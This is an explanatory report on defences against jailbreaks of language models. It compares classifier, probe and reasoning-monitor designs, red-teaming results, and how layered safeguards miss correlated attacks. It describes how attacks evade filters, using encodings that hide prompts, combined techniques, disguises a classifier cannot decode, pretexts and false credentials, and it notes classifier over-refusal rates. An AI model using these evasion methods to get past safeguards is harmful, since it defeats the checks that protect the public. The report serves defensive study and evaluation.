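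In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 16 attacks against eight defences, using 160 questions and averaging the results over up to nine models. Three of the defences were versions of Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, and a fourth was Prompt-Guard, a small classifier for jailbreak prompts. The other four were a moderation filter, a check for improbable text, a method that deletes parts of the prompt and checks what is left, and a reminder to the model to behave responsibly.

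Prompt-Guard cut the success rate to zero for nearly every attack that started from well-known public prompts, including one that succeeded 87% of the time without it. But an attack from the 2023 study by Wei and colleagues that combined a text encoding with instructions about the reply succeeded 28% of the time with or without Prompt-Guard. Four of the other defences did not reduce its success either.

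The encoding probably explains the failure. Used alone, it succeeded 16% of the time, and Prompt-Guard did not change that rate. In the combined attack, the encoding still hid the prompt from the detector, and the success rate was 12 percentage points higher. A filter may recognise a suspicious instruction in plain text but miss it when it is encoded, so testing a filter on each technique separately can make it look safer than it is.

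The averages can mislead because many of the nine models could barely read the encoding, and the combination succeeded far more often on GPT-4 (74%) than on the average model. The models also answered plain questions with no jailbreak 42% of the time, because the test included mild subjects such as political activity. Chu and colleagues measured how often attacks got past the defences and how often they succeeded, but not how many harmless requests the defences would block.

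### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers judge content by its subject, using rules that people can read and edit. Sharma and colleagues began with a constitution, a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as ways to obtain restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote requests of both kinds and answers to them. The researchers varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying jailbreak techniques, singly and in combination. They also had a model write new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, and added harmless text so that the classifiers would learn what to let through.

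One classifier checks the prompt. Another scores the answer while the model is writing it and stops the reply if the score passes a threshold. Developers train the second classifier to predict from each partial answer whether the complete one will be harmful. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The company offered up to $15,000 for a single attack that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). No attack in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

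The researchers also pooled each participant's reports to account for someone who tries several attacks in turn. By this measure, the best participant got fully detailed answers to six questions. In many of the higher-scoring reports, participants had exploited the grading instead of the classifiers, by softening the question until it was harmless or by producing very long answers that earned points for general technical content. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a programming error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

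The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it too strict to sell. The researchers then built a version that used less computing and covered only chemical weapons, and tested it on 5,681 attempts using techniques absent from its training data. The success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. This version refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 real conversations and needed 23.7% more computing than running the model without it.

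That result is good evidence that training on some combinations can protect against others. Performance also generally improved as the researchers altered the training examples in more ways. However, people spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, while the low overhead was measured on a different version. That version faced a fixed set of attempts, which could not adapt to its refusals. The prototype test found no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions that a later bug bounty on the first generation found one.

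### Judging the answer together with the question

A classifier that sees only the model's answer can miss harmful content if the prompt sets up a code in which innocent words stand for dangerous ones, since the answer will contain only the innocent words. A classifier that sees only the prompt may also fail, because the model may not assemble the harmful content until it replies.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer alongside the question as the model writes. To get past it, an attacker needs a disguise that the target model can decode but the classifier can't, even though both have the same text. The classifier therefore still has to match the model's ability to decode disguises, in line with the safety-capability parity that Wei and colleagues called for.

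The researchers tested four designs by paying people to attack them. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of eight weapons questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table shows the computation each design used relative to the older design, which Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for the comparison.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
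|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Internal probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Computing use fell because most traffic never reaches the classifier that needs more of it. In the final design, a check that takes very little computing screens all traffic and passes on about 5.5% for closer examination. This first check can be oversensitive because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

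The improvement in security is less certain than the reduction in cost. The vulnerability rate fell from 18.7 per million attempts with separate classifiers to 5.1 with the final system, but the second figure comes from a single vulnerability. If the two systems were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance that the final system had at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across both. The evidence for a difference between separate classifiers and the first exchange classifier is weaker, with a corresponding chance of about 25%. Attempts by the same person are also not independent, and the questions and payments changed between some of the tests.

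Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, measured from the 0.38% reported in 2025. The drop is only about a third when measured from the 0.073% rate of the rebuilt version of the older design. Most of the improvement for ordinary users therefore came from something other than the new architecture, such as better training data or different thresholds.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeded on all eight questions. If such a jailbreak took an average of 580 hours of similar work to find, and the chance of finding it was the same in every hour, a test of this length would miss it 5% of the time. The result rules out universal jailbreaks that people like these participants could easily find, but not ones that would take a skilled team several months to find.

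Classifiers can also reduce the value of attacks that succeed. Cunningham and colleagues used a set of difficult science questions to test two attacks of the kind that had defeated the separate classifiers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without an attack, 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Attackers who have to disguise both the question and the answer may get much less accurate information. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could preserve more accuracy. The strongest recent models also lose less accuracy when jailbroken.

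### Monitoring internal activity and reasoning

The cheap check in Anthropic's final design is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. At each piece of text, it estimates the probability of harm as

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is a list of numbers describing the model's activity, w and b are weights learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed a in order to write its reply, so the probe adds very little work. For an open-weight model from Google with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate about 377,000 operations per piece of text for the probe, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

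Training such a probe is harder than the formula suggests, because the labels apply to complete exchanges. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared opening. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 consecutive pieces of text, so that one odd word would not stop a reply.

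The best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Nobody had adapted these recorded attacks to the probe, so a live attacker might do better.

By contrast, the probes that Kirch and colleagues trained often failed on attack methods missing from their training data. Kirch and colleagues tried to predict from the prompt whether a jailbreak would succeed, and different techniques may succeed for different reasons. Anthropic's probe detects harmful content as the model writes, and that content varies less from one technique to another. If this explains the difference, monitoring the answer should work better against new combinations than learning to recognise each attack.

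Companies can also monitor the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Timm and colleagues recommend this because the reasoning may reveal that the model is about to comply, even if the answer is encoded or translated. The reasoning may also be harder for a user to disguise, because companies don't need to train it to follow users' instructions about style. These are arguments rather than test results. Monitoring is likely to be weak against persuasion, because a model that has accepted a false credential may describe the request as legitimate in its reasoning, leaving the monitor with nothing to flag.

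### How much another layer helps

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and 10% still get through. In general, two checks with the same miss rate m both fail with probability

m² + ρ · m(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they coincide. With m at 10% and ρ at 0.5, the result is 5.5%, which is much closer to one check than to two independent ones.

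A shared blind spot can make two checks' misses highly correlated. For example, 80 of 1,000 attacks might use a disguise that neither check can decode, and each check might independently miss 20 of the other 920. Each check alone would miss 10% of the attacks, and about 80 attacks, or 8%, would still get past both.

Combined attacks make such overlaps more likely because the attacker can add the same disguise to every request. The 8% in the example would then rise towards 100%, even though neither check had changed. An attacker can also choose a different technique for each safeguard, such as a disguise for the filter and a pretext for the model, so the safeguards may fail together for unrelated reasons. Testers can't predict this from miss rates on single techniques, because each of those attacks gives at least one safeguard a chance to work.

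A second check may add little if it is similar to the first. As a detector, GPT-5 missed 31 of the 91 jailbreaks without the list of techniques and 20 with it. Both versions missed the same 18 jailbreaks, compared with about seven expected if their misses had been independent. Running the two together would have caught 73 jailbreaks, only two more than the better version caught alone.

Chu and colleagues also ran their eight defences together. The table compares the results with a prediction based on the assumption that each defence stops the same share of successful attacks regardless of which attacks the others have already stopped.

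| Attack | No defence | Best single defence | All eight, if independent | All eight, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination from the 2023 study | 28% | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| Rewording with harmless synonyms | 63% | 41% | 26% | 36% |
| Automated search for fluent prompts | 45% | 25% | 6% | 17% |
| Rewriting by another model, version A | 64% | 33% | 5% | 16% |
| Rewriting by another model, version B | 65% | 35% | 9% | 19% |

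Adding layers helped in every case. The combined attack got through at close to the rate predicted for independent defences, so the defences' weaknesses to it mostly didn't overlap. Attacks written in natural language got through up to three times as often as predicted. Mild questions may account for some of the excess, because a question that no filter flags as harmful passes all eight. These averages don't show how much of the excess comes from mild questions and how much from a shared weakness to natural wording.

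Layers of different kinds should be less likely to miss the same attacks. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their red-teaming exercise on several versions of the system. A model with no refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the prompt classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the answer classifier cut it to 0.5%, so the answer classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the prompt classifier. The rates were low even without these defences, partly because participants had softened many of the questions.

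Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap more directly. Scores from their internal probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than scores from two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe's score with a classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers' scores. They chose the weights for each average on the same data they used to test it, which slightly favours all the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier.

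Layered systems have also been beaten, including one of Anthropic's two-stage designs, for which experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks after substantial effort.

Even fully independent layers mainly make a successful attack harder to find. If two checks together let through 1% of attacks, someone who tries 100 unrelated attacks has a 63% chance of at least one success, and can then reuse the prompt that worked. But a company that suspends accounts after repeated flagged attempts can stop many attackers before they find a prompt that works. Tests of single prompts don't measure this benefit.

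Timm and colleagues accordingly recommend filters that examine the whole conversation and can read common encodings, structured data and text inside images. They also advise developers to test techniques in combination as well as individually, and to turn each jailbreak they discover into a general pattern for future tests. In their view, the most robust safeguards they tested appear to result from more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers with ChatGPT Agent that July. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's system uses a fast classifier to find exchanges on sensitive topics such as biology, and sends only those to a check that needs more computation.

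### Safeguards on the newest models

Commercial safeguards may interrupt users more often than the classifier study's refusal rate of 0.05% suggests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards cautiously, and they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The company acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests. If, for example, the safeguards triggered in 4% of sessions, sessions averaged 20 requests and one request was caught in each affected session, they would have caught 0.2% of requests, four times the study's rate. Fable 5's safeguards also cover cybersecurity, where ordinary work and attacks often look alike.

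When the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, it goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. If they flag a harmless request by mistake, the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. An attacker who triggers the classifiers but gets past Opus 4.8's refusal training also gets a weaker answer, which limits the harm.

Anthropic has tightened and loosened these safeguards since the launch. By 1 July, it had added a classifier aimed at a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That is a strong result against a known attack, but it doesn't show how well the classifier works when an attacker combines the technique with others.

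In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). FAR.AI tested the model before this change, in the week of 13 July, so its finding of no universal jailbreaks for biology applies to the stricter safeguards. The looser ones may be just as secure if Anthropic removed only false alarms, but the July test can't confirm that.

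Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a similar compromise. Because the model was better at hacking, the company chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless or borderline uses. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. The company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which does not rule out jailbreaks that expose less dangerous information or work less reliably.

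Another way to reduce the burden on legitimate users is to give some of them different rules. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The public version can then be stricter without shutting out every specialist. But security then depends partly on screening applicants, and a false identity could be more useful to an attacker than any single jailbreak.

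The newest models from OpenAI and Google still gave some harmful answers in Gray Swan's November results. The attack success rates cover each model and its safeguards together, so they don't show which layer failed.

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the decision, also proposes that the law should require testing, auditing and evaluators who work inside AI companies. Outside evaluators with that kind of access could test each safeguard separately and then all of them together, which would show how often they miss the same attacks. The pause covers only new models, so Fable 5.2 remains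 on general release with its existing filters.
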